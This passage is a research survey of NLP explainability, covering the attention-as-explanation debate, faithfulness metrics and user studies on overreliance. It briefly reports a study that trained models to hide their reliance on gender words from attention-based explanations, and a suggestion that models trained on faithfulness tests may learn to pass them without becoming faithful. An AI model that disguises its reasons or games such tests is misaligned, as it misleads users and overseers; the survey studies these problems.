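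Only three of the 34 users mentioned compliance with regulations, compared with 20 who wanted to increase trust and 18 who wanted to debug models. In the 15 interviews, one person mentioned compliance as a motive. Most of these users had other reasons to want explanations, though this doesn't show how the law has affected research funding.

### Growth and influence

The field looks healthier by other measures. BlackboxNLP, a workshop on analysing and interpreting neural networks for language, began in 2018 and held its seventh meeting in 2024. ACL and EMNLP, the two conferences that Mosbach and colleagues studied, have had a dedicated track for this research since 2020. That track grew from 90 papers in 2020 to 160 in 2023, faster than any other track that existed throughout those years.

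Mosbach and colleagues tested the complaint that interpretability and analysis research has little effect on the rest of NLP. They built a citation network of about 185,000 papers and surveyed 138 people, 61 percent of whom worked on other topics. Most citations of interpretability and analysis papers came from outside the subfield. Of the respondents outside it, 60 percent said the research had given them ideas for their own, and 65 percent said it had changed their view of what models can and can't do. More than a third of the outside papers it had strongly influenced proposed new methods, including ways to reduce bias.

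The subfield's influence had limits. Of the 50 most cited papers outside it, 28 were not strongly influenced by it. Most respondents thought NLP would have progressed more slowly without this research, but not that progress would have been impossible. People who worked on it rated its contribution lower than outsiders did. When asked what was missing, a quarter of those who answered mentioned a unified understanding or the big picture, and a tenth mentioned agreement on trustworthy methods.

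This is good evidence that researchers find the work valuable, but not that explanations help people like CK, who wanted to know why a phone company had turned her down. PhD students were the largest group of respondents, and only one respondent was an industry practitioner who did not do research. The definition was also broad, so many of the papers were analyses of how models behave and contained no explanation for a user.

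The supply of tools has grown too. Researchers can download implementations of LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients, and datasets in which people have marked or written reasons for each label. Newer tools are meant to make the results easier to use. *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (2026) describes one for studies of a language model's internal parts, and *ExCritique* (2026) presents a visual interface for evaluating large numbers of AI-generated explanations. The interface's designers first interviewed nine researchers and practitioners about how they judged such explanations, and three had never had to judge their quality directly. The need for such a tool fits the complaint from Moshkovitz and colleagues' respondents that they did not know how to check the explanations they had.

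### Why has progress been slow?

Explainability is still immature partly because the problem itself is hard. Tedeschi and colleagues point out that evaluating explanations is hard to automate, whereas a program can mark thousands of right or wrong answers in seconds. NLP researchers have competed on leaderboards built around automatic scores, which reward more accurate models but not more understandable ones. It is also unclear what form an explanation should take. Highlighted words may be enough for a restaurant review, but they are less helpful when the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another. Even people find it hard to write an informative reason for that decision.

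Moshkovitz and colleagues argue that researchers on explanations have no sign of progress as clear as the rising accuracy that deep learning researchers could see in their models. They are replying to a common defence of the field, that useful methods often come before theory, as they did in deep learning. Their reply seems right as long as faithfulness is so hard to measure.

The models also keep changing. Some of the methods that Danilevsky and colleagues listed in 2020 relied on the gates of LSTMs, networks that read a text one word at a time and use gates to control what they retain. Transformers, the design behind today's language models, don't have these gates, so those methods lost much of their use. LIME and deletion still work when the design changes, but Dhaini and colleagues' interviewees found their usual methods infeasible for large language models.

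Research topics have also shifted. Of the NLP papers in the 2020 survey, 58 percent used feature importance. Only 18 percent of the machine learning papers from 2023 and 2024 dealt with feature attribution, while 31 percent dealt with concept-based explanations and 19 percent with mechanistic interpretability, the study of what a network's internal parts compute. The two sets of papers come from different conferences, so the shift may be smaller than it looks. Practitioners have not made the same shift, as 24 of the 34 in the 2026 survey still used feature attribution.

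Turnover makes it harder for findings to accumulate, but it doesn't explain the missing user studies and definitions. A careful 2019 experiment on how people read highlighted words would still be informative in 2026, whichever model had chosen the words. Danilevsky and colleagues also suggest testing explanation methods on readable models, which don't go out of date. The weights of the restaurant word-count model, for example, are visible, so anyone can tell when a method misreports them.

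Restricted access to leading models is a more recent obstacle. Google published BERT's parameters in 2018 and OpenAI published GPT-2's in 2019, so researchers could fully examine some of the strongest language models of the time. In 2020, OpenAI offered GPT-3 only through a programming interface. The papers in Danilevsky and colleagues' survey date from before or around that change, and nearly two-thirds of them had no formal evaluation. Closed models therefore can't have caused the weak testing, but they make some of it harder to fix because outsiders can't examine their internals.

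Some of Mosbach and colleagues' respondents complained that this research has little impact on the most capable models, and access probably matters more for this complaint than for the others. Open models can partly substitute for closed ones. The Allen Institute for AI has published the parameters, training data and code of its OLMo models, so researchers can trace a spurious cue back to the texts it came from. If they find one in OLMo, they can try the same sentences on a closed commercial model to see whether it makes the same mistakes, but only the company can inspect the model's internals to check whether the mistakes have the same cause.

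## How can anyone check that an explanation is true of the model?

Researchers can't check an explanation against a known right answer, as they can check a machine translation against a human one. The right answer would be the model's actual reason for its output, and anyone who knew that wouldn't need the explanation. Having all the model's parameters doesn't solve this. Every test of faithfulness therefore measures something observable, such as how the output changes when researchers delete a word, and relies on an argument that this is evidence about the model's reasons. Researchers mostly disagree about those arguments.

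### Why people cannot mark the answers

Jacovi and Goldberg advise against testing faithfulness by asking people whether an explanation looks right, or by comparing it with words they have marked. People who don't know how the model works can only judge whether the explanation is plausible. The problem is clearest when the model is wrong. The word-count model labels "The food was not bad" as negative because it counts "not" and "bad" as separate complaints. An annotator who sees that the review is favourable would mark "not bad" as the reason for a positive label, but the model gave a negative one.

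Better decisions by users don't prove that explanations are faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust outputs with highlighted punctuation, and their decisions would improve. But every explanation would be false, because the highlights wouldn't show how the model reached its output.

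Jacovi and Goldberg also identify three assumptions behind the tests researchers use instead. The first is that two models that make the same predictions must reason in the same way, so a method that explains them differently is unfaithful. The second is that a model reasons similarly about similar texts, so its explanations of them should be similar. The third, which deletion tests rely on, is that some words matter more than others and each contributes independently of the rest. Words clearly don't contribute independently in a phrase like "not bad", where "not" changes the effect of "bad". The first assumption matters in the dispute over attention.

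### The dispute over attention

In 2019, three papers tested whether attention weights explain a classifier's output. In a typical classifier of the time, an LSTM read the text in both directions and produced a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for each word. The attention mechanism computed a score e_i for each hidden state and turned the scores into weights:

α_i = exp(e_i) / Σ_k exp(e_k).

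The attention weights are positive and add up to 1. The classifier used them to take a weighted average of the hidden states and made its prediction from that average. If "not" had a weight of 0.45 and "bad" had 0.40, researchers would shade those two words darkly and present the picture as the reason for the label.

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, argued that if attention weights explained a model's output, they should agree with other measures of importance, and different weights should lead to different outputs. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. Across their datasets, the average correlation of attention weights ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 with gradients and from 0.05 to 0.44 with scores from deleting one word at a time. Gradients and deletion scores generally agreed more with each other than with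 attention weights.

Jain and Wallace then changed the attention weights and left the rest of the network alone. In one negative film review, the original weights emphasised the word "waste". They found another set that emphasised "was" and gave the same prediction, a 0.01 probability of "positive". Shuffling the weights at random changed this output by a median of only 0.006. For many texts, they found weights almost as different from the originals as possible that changed the output by no more than 0.01. The main exception was hospital notes that the network had classed as showing diabetes. A few words seemed to decide the label in those notes, and moving attention away from them changed it.

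Jain and Wallace suspect that the LSTM mixes the words together before attention is applied. In these networks, the total behind the prediction is the weighted average of the totals each hidden state would give by itself. Suppose all five hidden states for "The food was not bad" contain information about the whole sentence, and each would give a total between 2.0 and 2.4. Any set of weights then gives a total in that range, and a probability between 0.88 and 0.92, so all the weight could move from "not" to "food" with hardly any effect. When Jain and Wallace replaced the LSTM with a layer that processed each word separately, the average correlation between attention weights and gradients rose to between 0.48 and 0.84.

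In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) set an easier test, leaving aside the original words and asking only whether the attention weights showed which hidden states mattered to the prediction. They set one weight to zero, rescaled the others to add up to 1, and checked whether the label changed. In the models they describe in most detail, removing the state with the highest weight left the label unchanged in more than 84 percent of test texts on each of four datasets. This isn't always a failure of attention, since a text about sport may mention it in several sentences, any one of which is enough for the right label.

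Serrano and Smith removed states until the label changed. Removing them in order of attention weight often took fewer removals than removing them at random, but ordering them by gradient usually took fewer still. For every model that mixed words before the attention layer, the gradient order was faster on at least 1.6 times as many texts as the attention order was. In models without mixing, attention did about as well as gradients or better. Serrano and Smith concluded that attention is a noisy indicator of importance.

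Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied to Jain and Wallace in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They accepted the weak correlations but objected to the altered weights. A network learns the parameters that compute its attention weights together with all its other parameters, so it would not have produced the weights that a researcher substitutes for a single text. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention can be *an* explanation without being the only one.

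Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests. The first checked whether the network needed attention at all. On two news datasets, giving every word equal weight lowered the F1 score (a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect) only from 0.964 to 0.960 and from 0.942 to 0.934. Shuffling the weights on these datasets could not have revealed much, so they dropped both.

The second test was to train the same network eight times from different random starting points. For notes without diabetes, the attention weights varied a lot between runs anyway, which made Jain and Wallace's altered weights less remarkable. But this variation also counts against attention as an explanation, because the explanation a patient gets could depend on the random numbers used in training.

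In the third test, Wiegreffe and Pinter gave the weights to a simpler network that looked at each word in isolation. If the weights were arbitrary, they wouldn't help this network. In the fourth test, they trained a second LSTM to imitate the first one's outputs while using different attention weights. The table shows the simpler network's F1 scores, including those with the second LSTM's weights.

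| Weights given to the simpler network | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short film reviews | Long film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for every word | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simpler network itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| From the original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| From the LSTM trained to use different weights | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights helped the simpler network more than the weights it learned itself, so they contain information about which words matter for the task. However, a word can be useful for diagnosing diabetes without being the reason for a particular network's diagnosis.

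The fourth test supported Jain and Wallace more than the paper's title suggests. On the long film reviews, the imitating LSTM reached an F1 score of 0.906, against 0.902 for the original, even though its attention weights were quite different. When Wiegreffe and Pinter made the weights almost as different as possible, it still scored 0.888. The original model was harder to imitate on the diabetes notes, where the same change lowered the score from 0.775 to about 0.64.

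### What the exchange settled

Both sides eventually agreed that a high attention weight doesn't prove that a word caused the output. Wiegreffe and Pinter say their results are a reason for caution for anyone seeking one true, faithful interpretation from attention. They add that the results don't affect work that aims only for plausible explanations, since the same output can have several.

The imitation test also can't show that attention is unfaithful unless one assumes that networks with the same outputs work the same way. The two LSTMs might use different words to reach the same labels, so each set of weights could be faithful to its own network. For example, one restaurant review classifier could rely on "delicious" and another on "recommend", and they would agree on most favourable reviews.

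A later experiment got around this problem by giving the network a reason the researchers already knew. In *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (2020), Danish Pruthi and colleagues trained models to put very little attention on certain words, such as those that reveal a person's gender, while still relying on them, with little loss of accuracy. The resulting explanations misled people into thinking that a biased model did not use gender. A company could use the same trick to hide that a hiring tool like Amazon's relies on the word "women's".

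These findings mostly concern networks that few people would now build. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) points out that the debate was largely about simple LSTM classifiers with a single attention mechanism, whereas a Transformer has many. The smaller version of BERT has 12 in each of its 12 layers, which gives 144 sets of weights for one text, with no obvious way to choose among them. Every layer also mixes the words again, so the mixing that made the weights hard to interpret in LSTMs happens many times over. The paper sensibly suggests replacing attention with methods designed to measure how much each input word matters, but Jain and Wallace had already warned that those methods aren't ground truth either.

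### Deleting the rationale

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, tried to give the field a common set of tests. They assembled seven datasets in which people had marked the evidence for each label, with tasks that included classifying film reviews, checking claims and answering questions. Agreement with those marks measures plausibility. For faithfulness, they proposed two scores based on deletion. Let x be the text, r the rationale, j the label the model predicted and m(x)_j the probability it gave that label. Then

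comprehensiveness = m(x)_j − m(x∖r)_j

sufficiency = m(x)_j − m(r)_j,

where x∖r is the text without the rationale. Comprehensiveness is how far the probability falls when the rationale is removed, so a high score is good. Sufficiency is how far it falls when only the rationale is kept, so, despite the name, a low score is good.

The invented classifier from the attribution examples gives "The food was not bad" 0.90, "The food was" 0.50 and "The food was bad" 0.10. Suppose it also gives "not bad" 0.85 and "not" 0.45 when each appears alone.

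| Rationale | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| "not bad" | 0.90 − 0.50 = 0.40 | 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05 |
| "not" | 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80 | 0.90 − 0.45 = 0.45 |

Most people would say that "not bad" is the better explanation, and it scores higher on sufficiency. But "not" scores higher on comprehensiveness, even though it is only half of the phrase that decided the label. This is because deleting "not" leaves a complaint, while deleting both words leaves a sentence with no opinion in it.

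Repetition can also make comprehensiveness misleading. If a review calls the food "delicious" in three places and any one is enough for the classifier, deleting one changes nothing. A rationale that names only that one would score zero for comprehensiveness even if the classifier had used it. Sufficiency is flawed too, because a rationale consisting of the entire text always gets a perfect score of zero.

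The test therefore has to control for length. Many methods give every word a score instead of choosing a rationale, so DeYoung and colleagues delete the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 percent of words in turn and average the results. To measure sufficiency, they keep only those words at each level and again average the results. The table shows the results for film reviews. The agreement score measures how highly a method ranks the words people marked, where 1 is a perfect score.

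| Source of the scores | Agreement with people | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 |
| Gradient | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.112 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| Random | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 |

Of the three methods, attention agreed best with people and LIME worst, but the order was reversed for comprehensiveness. Attention agreed best with people on five of the seven datasets, and LIME had the best comprehensiveness on six. This is good evidence that, in practice, one method can give more plausible but less faithful explanations than another, at least by these measures.

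It is weaker evidence that LIME is the most faithful method, because LIME computes its scores by deleting words and the test deletes words too. Doing well on the test shows that LIME predicts the effects of deletion, which is useful to know, but faithfulness may involve more than that.

In a model with a separate selector and predictor, the predictor receives only the words that the selector passes on. DeYoung and colleagues therefore treat these rationales as faithful by construction and, instead of running such tests, report only the rationales' agreement with people. They note that this assumes the two parts are independent. The selector processes the whole text, so if the two parts are trained together, they could develop a code in which the selector passes on "the" for favourable reviews and "was" for unfavourable ones. The rationale "the" would then be exactly what the predictor used,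 but it would not explain why the review counted as favourable.

### When the deleted text is strange

The most serious objection to deletion tests, which also applies to deletion scores, is that fragments such as "The food was not" are unlike the training data. A method could score well on comprehensiveness by choosing words whose removal breaks the grammar, even if the classifier made little use of them. The problem is worse for sufficiency, because a rationale is usually a small part of the text and what remains is often a few disconnected words.

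Researchers have tried several ways to reduce this problem. Serrano and Smith rescaled the remaining attention weights because the weighted average would otherwise have shrunk towards zero, which never happened in training. Hase and colleagues trained models on incomplete texts, though this produces a new model.

In 2019, Sara Hooker and colleagues introduced a procedure called ROAR, developed for images. They deleted the parts that an explanation method had marked as important from all the training examples, trained a new model on what was left, and measured how much accuracy fell. Because the new model is trained on incomplete inputs, their unfamiliarity no longer explains the fall. Many popular methods did no better than deleting parts at random. But ROAR tests a new model instead of the original, and the new model can learn to use something else. If every favourable review contains both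 "delicious" and "recommend", a classifier may rely on "delicious" alone. A faithful explanation would mark only "delicious" as important, but after that word was deleted, the retrained classifier would switch to "recommend" and lose no accuracy, making the explanation look wrong.

A less drastic approach is to remove only part of each word's embedding. Zhao and Aletras (2023) blank out some of its numbers at random, in a proportion that depends on the word's attribution score. The model then receives a weakened version of the text instead of a fragment. Sun describes this as a way to reduce unnatural inputs. It probably does, but a partly erased embedding doesn't correspond to a word either, so someone would have to show that the model's output on it is still meaningful.

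Even if words could be deleted perfectly, the scores would be hard to compare across models. For the restaurant classifier, deleting "not" and then "bad" leaves the probability first 0.80 and then 0.40 below its original value, an average drop of 0.60. The opposite order gives drops of 0.35 and 0.40, an average of 0.375. These are the only two possible rankings of the words, so they give the highest and lowest possible scores. Another classifier might barely react to any deletion, so that its best possible ranking scored 0.10. A researcher who compared the raw scores would conclude that the first classifier's worst explanation is far more faithful than the second's best. Edin and colleagues (2025) solve this by rescaling each score between the lowest and highest possible for that model and text. They found that rescaling could substantially change earlier comparisons between models.

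### Planting the answer

Researchers can check an explanation against a known answer if they control what the model learns to rely on. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2022), Jasmijn Bastings and colleagues inserted artificial cues into ordinary training texts so that a classifier would learn to rely on them, then checked whether attribution methods ranked the cues as most important.

A researcher could add the meaningless word "zeb" to some of the restaurant reviews used to train a model and label all of those reviews positive. After training, she inserts "zeb" into complaints. If the model's predictions all change to positive, she knows that "zeb" caused the change, and a faithful explanation method should give it the highest score. An explanation that highlights "terrible service" instead is wrong, however sensible it looks. She can score the explanation without asking people to judge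 it or deleting words from the text.

Bastings and colleagues also used more complicated cues. In one, a word mattered only when another word was present, and in another, the label depended on the order of two words. They tested four families of methods on LSTMs and BERT. Some of the most popular configurations gave poor results even with simple cues, while a plain gradient score, which earlier researchers had considered too crude, worked remarkably well for BERT. The results also depended on the settings, so there may be no single answer to whether "integrated gradients" or "LIME" is faithful.

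This is the most convincing kind of test so far, because part of the model's reason is known, but it covers easy cases. A planted word is rare, appears in one place and determines the label by itself. A method that finds "zeb" might still misrepresent how the classifier handles "not bad", where the reason is a combination of ordinary words. Failing the test is therefore strong evidence against a method, stronger than passing is in its favour.

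### Disagreement between methods and between tests

When there is no known correct explanation to compare against, people often check whether different methods agree. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues interviewed data scientists and compared six explanation methods on tables, text and images. The methods often disagreed about which features mattered most, and the data scientists often chose between them by ad hoc rules.

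Disagreement doesn't show that either method is wrong, since deletion and Shapley values measure different things about "bad". Methods that agree may also share an error. LIME and Kernel SHAP both give the model texts with missing words, so if the model reacts oddly to fragments, both explanations could be off in the same direction. The argument from low correlations in the attention dispute also relies on comparing methods, so it has the same weakness, and Jain and Wallace acknowledge that how strong the correlation should be is subjective.

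Tests of faithfulness also give conflicting results. In the ERASER results, gradients scored better than attention on comprehensiveness on all seven datasets, but worse on sufficiency on five of them. On four datasets, attention did no better on sufficiency than random scores. Two teams using the same benchmark could reach opposite conclusions about which method to use if one reported only comprehensiveness and the other only sufficiency.

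Chan, Kong and Liang (2022) compared such tests by measuring how often each scored a real explanation above a random one. They found that the tests gave conflicting rankings, and that comprehensiveness and sufficiency did better than the alternatives. But telling a real explanation from a random one is easier than the booking site's task, which is to choose between two explanations that both look reasonable.

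In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025), Zaman and Srivastava evaluated tests of whether an explanation written in sentences is true of the model. They edited facts stored in a language model, so they knew which of two explanations fitted the edited model. A good test should score that explanation higher. The tests' success rates varied with the task and the model, and none was reliable everywhere.

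In experiments described in Sun's thesis, submitted in July 2026, Sun and colleagues trained language models to score better on particular tests of their written reasoning. If the tests measure the same property, a model that improves on one should improve on the others. Some of the tests change the reasoning text and check whether the answer changes, while others make the model unlearn what a step of the reasoning says. Gains on one text-changing test did not consistently carry over to other text-changing tests. Gains carried over between the two types to some extent, but not equally in both directions.

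Sun concludes that the tests capture different aspects of faithfulness and should be used together. Alternatively, the models may have learned to pass a particular test without their explanations becoming more faithful. Either way, improvement on one test is not enough to show that a model's explanations have become more faithful.

Some tests may measure their own side effects. Sun cites a 2026 study in which making a model unlearn irrelevant or shuffled text also changed the unlearning scores substantially. If unlearning such text has much the same effect as unlearning a reasoning step, the score is weak evidence about that step. Deletion scores need the same kind of check, which is why the random row in the ERASER table is useful.

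Users may also want to know something that a faithfulness score doesn't measure. Sun and colleagues tested whether highlighted words show when a language model has used a document supplied with the question rather than what it learned in training. They found that highlights with high faithfulness scores were not necessarily good indicators of this. Someone who wants to know whether the booking site's chatbot used the restaurant's menu would need a test of that specific claim.

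### What a valid test would need

Suppose two classifiers of restaurant reviews both label "The food was not bad" as positive, one because of the word "food" and the other because it combines "not" and "bad". A valid test should identify "food" as the better explanation for the first and "not bad" for the second. Comparing explanations with words that people have marked fails, because it gives "not bad" the higher score for both. Deleting words may work here, but researchers can confirm this only if they already know which words each classifier uses. They therefore need to check tests of faithfulness on models whose reasons are already known.

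Researchers can know part of a model's reason for an output by planting cues or editing facts, and all of it by using a readable model. Sun also cites recent work with tasks in which a model can't produce the right output without carrying out certain intermediate steps, so a correct output reveals part of the computation. All of these cases are narrower than ordinary use, and Sun warns that an answer key built for one task may not work for others. A test that works on several unrelated kinds of known reason would be more credible than one that works only on planted words.

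The test should also differ enough from the methods it compares that LIME doesn't score best merely because LIME and the test both delete words. It should reject plausible but wrong explanations as well as random ones. The model has to be able to handle the altered texts. If the test deletes words, that probably means training the model on incomplete texts from the start.

Finally, evaluations should measure how faithful a method is, not just whether it ever fails. For any method, a determined researcher can find a text on which it fails, and Jacovi and Goldberg consider the resulting series of negative papers unproductive. A method might be good enough for film reviews but not for question answering, or reliable for some groups of similar texts and not for others. The editor at the booking site could use a statement like "for reviews under 20 words, the highlighted words include the deciding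 ones 95 percent of the time", if someone had measured it on reviews like his.

Researchers have not agreed on how to calculate a faithfulness score for a model whose reasons are unknown. Jacovi and Goldberg left the formal definition as a challenge to the field in 2020, and six years later Sun still calls faithfulness an open validation problem.

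## Do explanations help people decide when to trust a system?

The editor at the booking site has to accept the classifier's right labels and reject its wrong ones. If an explanation only makes him trust the classifier more, he may accept more of both. Researchers call accepting wrong outputs overreliance. Sun notes that it can come from too much trust, but also from mistakes or a wish to avoid responsibility.

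*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes trust from warranted trust. A person trusts a model to do something specific, such as label reviews correctly, if she believes that it can and accepts the risk that it won't. Her trust is warranted only if the model's real ability causes it. If an editor trusts a classifier because its interface looks professional, he would still trust it if it became much less accurate, so his trust is unwarranted even when the classifier works well. The paper suggests testing whether trust is warranted by making the model better or worse and measuring how much people's trust changes.

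Most researchers use a simpler check. They give people a mix of right and wrong outputs and count how many of each those people accept. Suppose the editor reviews 100 labels, 60 right and 40 wrong, and reverses every label he rejects.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right labels accepted, out of 60 | 45 | 55 |
| Wrong labels accepted, out of 40 | 20 | 30 |
| All labels accepted | 65 | 85 |
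| Correct decisions | 45 + 20 = 65 | 55 + 10 = 65 |

The explanations lead him to accept 85 labels instead of 65, but his accuracy stays the same because he accepts ten more right labels and ten more wrong ones.

Explanations would look useful with a better classifier. If 90 of the 100 labels were right and he accepted right and wrong labels at the same rates as before, explanations would raise his correct decisions from about 73 to 85. That is still fewer than the 90 he could get by accepting every label without reading it.

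### Can people predict what the model will do?

Simulatability measures how well people can predict a model's outputs, which they should be able to do if they understand why the model produces them. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) tested this with 32 undergraduates who had studied some computer science or statistics. One model classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and another predicted from personal records whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year.

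In one test, the students studied 16 examples of the model's outputs, then predicted its outputs for new inputs. They studied the same examples again with explanations and predicted again. In the other test, they saw an input with its output and predicted what the model would do with an altered version, first without an explanation and then with one. The model was right on half of the inputs, so students couldn't do well just by giving the correct answer.

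Hase and Bansal compared five kinds of explanation. LIME gave word scores, and Anchor gave a rule, such as a word that makes the same label very likely whenever it is present. A third method showed a similar training example (a prototype), a fourth showed a series of edits that would reverse the label, and the fifth combined the other four. Without explanations, the students correctly predicted about 63 percent of the outputs for reviews and 71 percent for income records. The table shows how many percentage points the explanations added.

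| Explanation | Film reviews | Income records |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 |
| Edits that reverse the label | −1.9 | +5.3 |
| Combination | +3.8 | +0.3 |

Only LIME's gain on income records was statistically significant. The experiment was too small to rule out a useful effect on text, since the 95 percent confidence interval for LIME on reviews runs from about −9 to +11 points. When Hase and Bansal grouped the results by type of test, prototypes helped significantly with altered inputs, by 9.5 points. In total, two of 20 comparisons were significant, and about one would be expected by chance even if no explanation helped.

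One of their examples shows how an explanation can fail. The model labelled "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive. Changing "bittersweet" to "teary", "rich" to "vibrant" and "human" to "devoid" made the label negative. Anchor's rule mentioned only "bittersweet", so it did not apply to the altered sentence. LIME gave all three replaced words tiny weights, which suggested that the label would stay the same. Only seven of the 13 predictions people made with explanations were right.

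The students also rated how well each explanation showed the reasons for an output. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that higher ratings were associated with better predictions.

### Do people and models do better together?

Earlier researchers had reported that explanations improved people's decisions. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that the AI in these experiments was usually much more accurate than the people. In one experiment, people judging whether hotel reviews were genuine were 51.1 percent accurate on their own and 74.6 percent accurate with the AI's help, while the AI alone was 87.0 percent accurate. The explanations had brought people's accuracy closer to the AI's, but the AI would have done better without the people.

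Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 crowd workers to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Each condition had about 100 participants. Everyone with AI assistance saw the AI's answer and confidence, and some also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation was either highlights from LIME or phrases picked by one of the researchers. For the LSAT, it was a short argument that a researcher had written or adapted from a textbook.

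On beer reviews, people alone were right 82 percent of the time and the AI 84 percent. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence reached 89 percent, and those who also saw LIME's highlights for that answer reached 88 percent. On all three tasks, people and the AI together did better than either alone, but adding explanations did not significantly improve their accuracy. For beer reviews and the LSAT, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, as in the editor's table.

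The exception was book reviews, where explanations made people about 5 percent more accurate when the AI was wrong, possibly because most of its mistakes were obvious to a human reader. Bansal and colleagues also tried giving arguments for two answers whenever the AI's confidence was low. People then agreed with its uncertain answers less often, but their overall accuracy did not improve because they still had to work out which of those answers to reject.

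A smaller study suggests that people often accept highlighted words as support for a label even when the words are chosen at random. In *Testing the effectiveness of saliency-based explainability in NLP using randomized survey-based experiments*, Rahimi and Jain (2022) showed 56 people ten reviews with labels and highlighted words. A gradient method chose the words in five reviews. In the other five, the researchers chose them at random, excluding the five words that the gradient method ranked highest. Participants accepted about 80 percent of the gradient method's highlights as good support for the label, but also 52 percent of the random ones. This is weak evidence about overreliance, because some of the random words may have supported the label. The researchers also assumed that all ten labels were right, so the study could not test whether people would reject a wrong one.

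### What changes when a chatbot writes the explanation?

Chatbots usually support their answers with prose instead of highlighted words. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, call this supporting detail an explanation without assuming that it reflects how the model reached its answer. They asked 308 American adults eight factual questions with two possible answers each. They prepared the responses with ChatGPT and Perplexity, an AI search engine, and presented them as coming from a fictional model. Half of the answers were wrong. Responses came with an explanation, links to three sources, both or neither.

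The last column of the table averages participants' accuracy over right and wrong answers.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Participants' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

When people saw only an answer, they were more likely to accept wrong answers than right ones, because the researchers had deliberately chosen questions that most people get wrong. Explanations made people more likely to accept both. They also made people less curious. For right answers without sources, an explanation reduced the share of participants who wanted to ask a follow-up question from 71 to 28 percent. Sources without an explanation made people more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones.

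Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. For example, one began with the claim that more than two-thirds of South America's people live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which would make Brazil's share roughly half. Participants still accepted 69.7 percent of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3 percent of those with consistent ones. Kim and colleagues did not plant the contradictions, so the acceptance rate may also have been lower because those three questions were easier.

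The length and wording of an explanation also affect people's trust. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2025) found that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers even when the answers were no more accurate. Adjusting the explanations to reflect the model's own confidence made people better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

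Sun sorts most remedies for overreliance into those that show how certain the model is and those that push people to consider the evidence themselves. *PaperTrail* (2026), which presents a tool for checking a chatbot's claims about research papers, summarises experiments in which marking uncertain words or withholding the direct answer reduced overreliance. But these measures often took up users' time, and they did not reliably help people rely on the model at the right moments, since a person can avoid overreliance by distrusting everything, including right answers.

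### Reasoning traces and arguments on both sides

Some language models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and users may see this text or a summary of it. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested how reading it affects people who can't solve the problem themselves. They gave high school graduates eight maths, physics and chemistry questions from the entrance exam for India's top engineering colleges, along with answers from DeepSeek R1. Half of the answers were wrong, and participants earned 25 cents for each one they correctly judged as right or wrong. Each condition had 25 participants.

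| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |

Palod and colleagues conclude that only the two-sided arguments helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, but their figures don't support such a sharp contrast. The full reasoning raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 points without raising acceptance of wrong ones, and the gap between the two was the same as with the two-sided arguments. Each percentage is also based on only about 100 judgements, so the standard error for a comparison between two conditions is about 7 points. The fall in acceptance of wrong answers from 54.2 to 46.9 percent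 could easily be due to chance.

The participants' opinions of the explanations give more reason for concern. In 83 percent of cases, they said the one-sided argument had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer, although a different model had written the argument afterwards. They said the same of the full reasoning in 56.5 percent of cases. When they found the reasoning helpful, they accepted 86.7 percent of the answers but judged only 55.8 percent correctly.

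### Were these fair tests?

Defenders of explanations can object that the tasks were artificial. Jacovi and colleagues argue that trust requires risk, so asking people whether they trust a model on a trivial task does not measure trust. They judged that only two or three of the seven datasets in ERASER involved both real effort for a reader and serious consequences for a mistake. Participants in the study by Bansal and colleagues needed only about 17 seconds to judge a review, so they had little use for highlighted words. The objection is weaker for the LSAT questions and exam problems, which were hard and for which participants earned money for correct answers.

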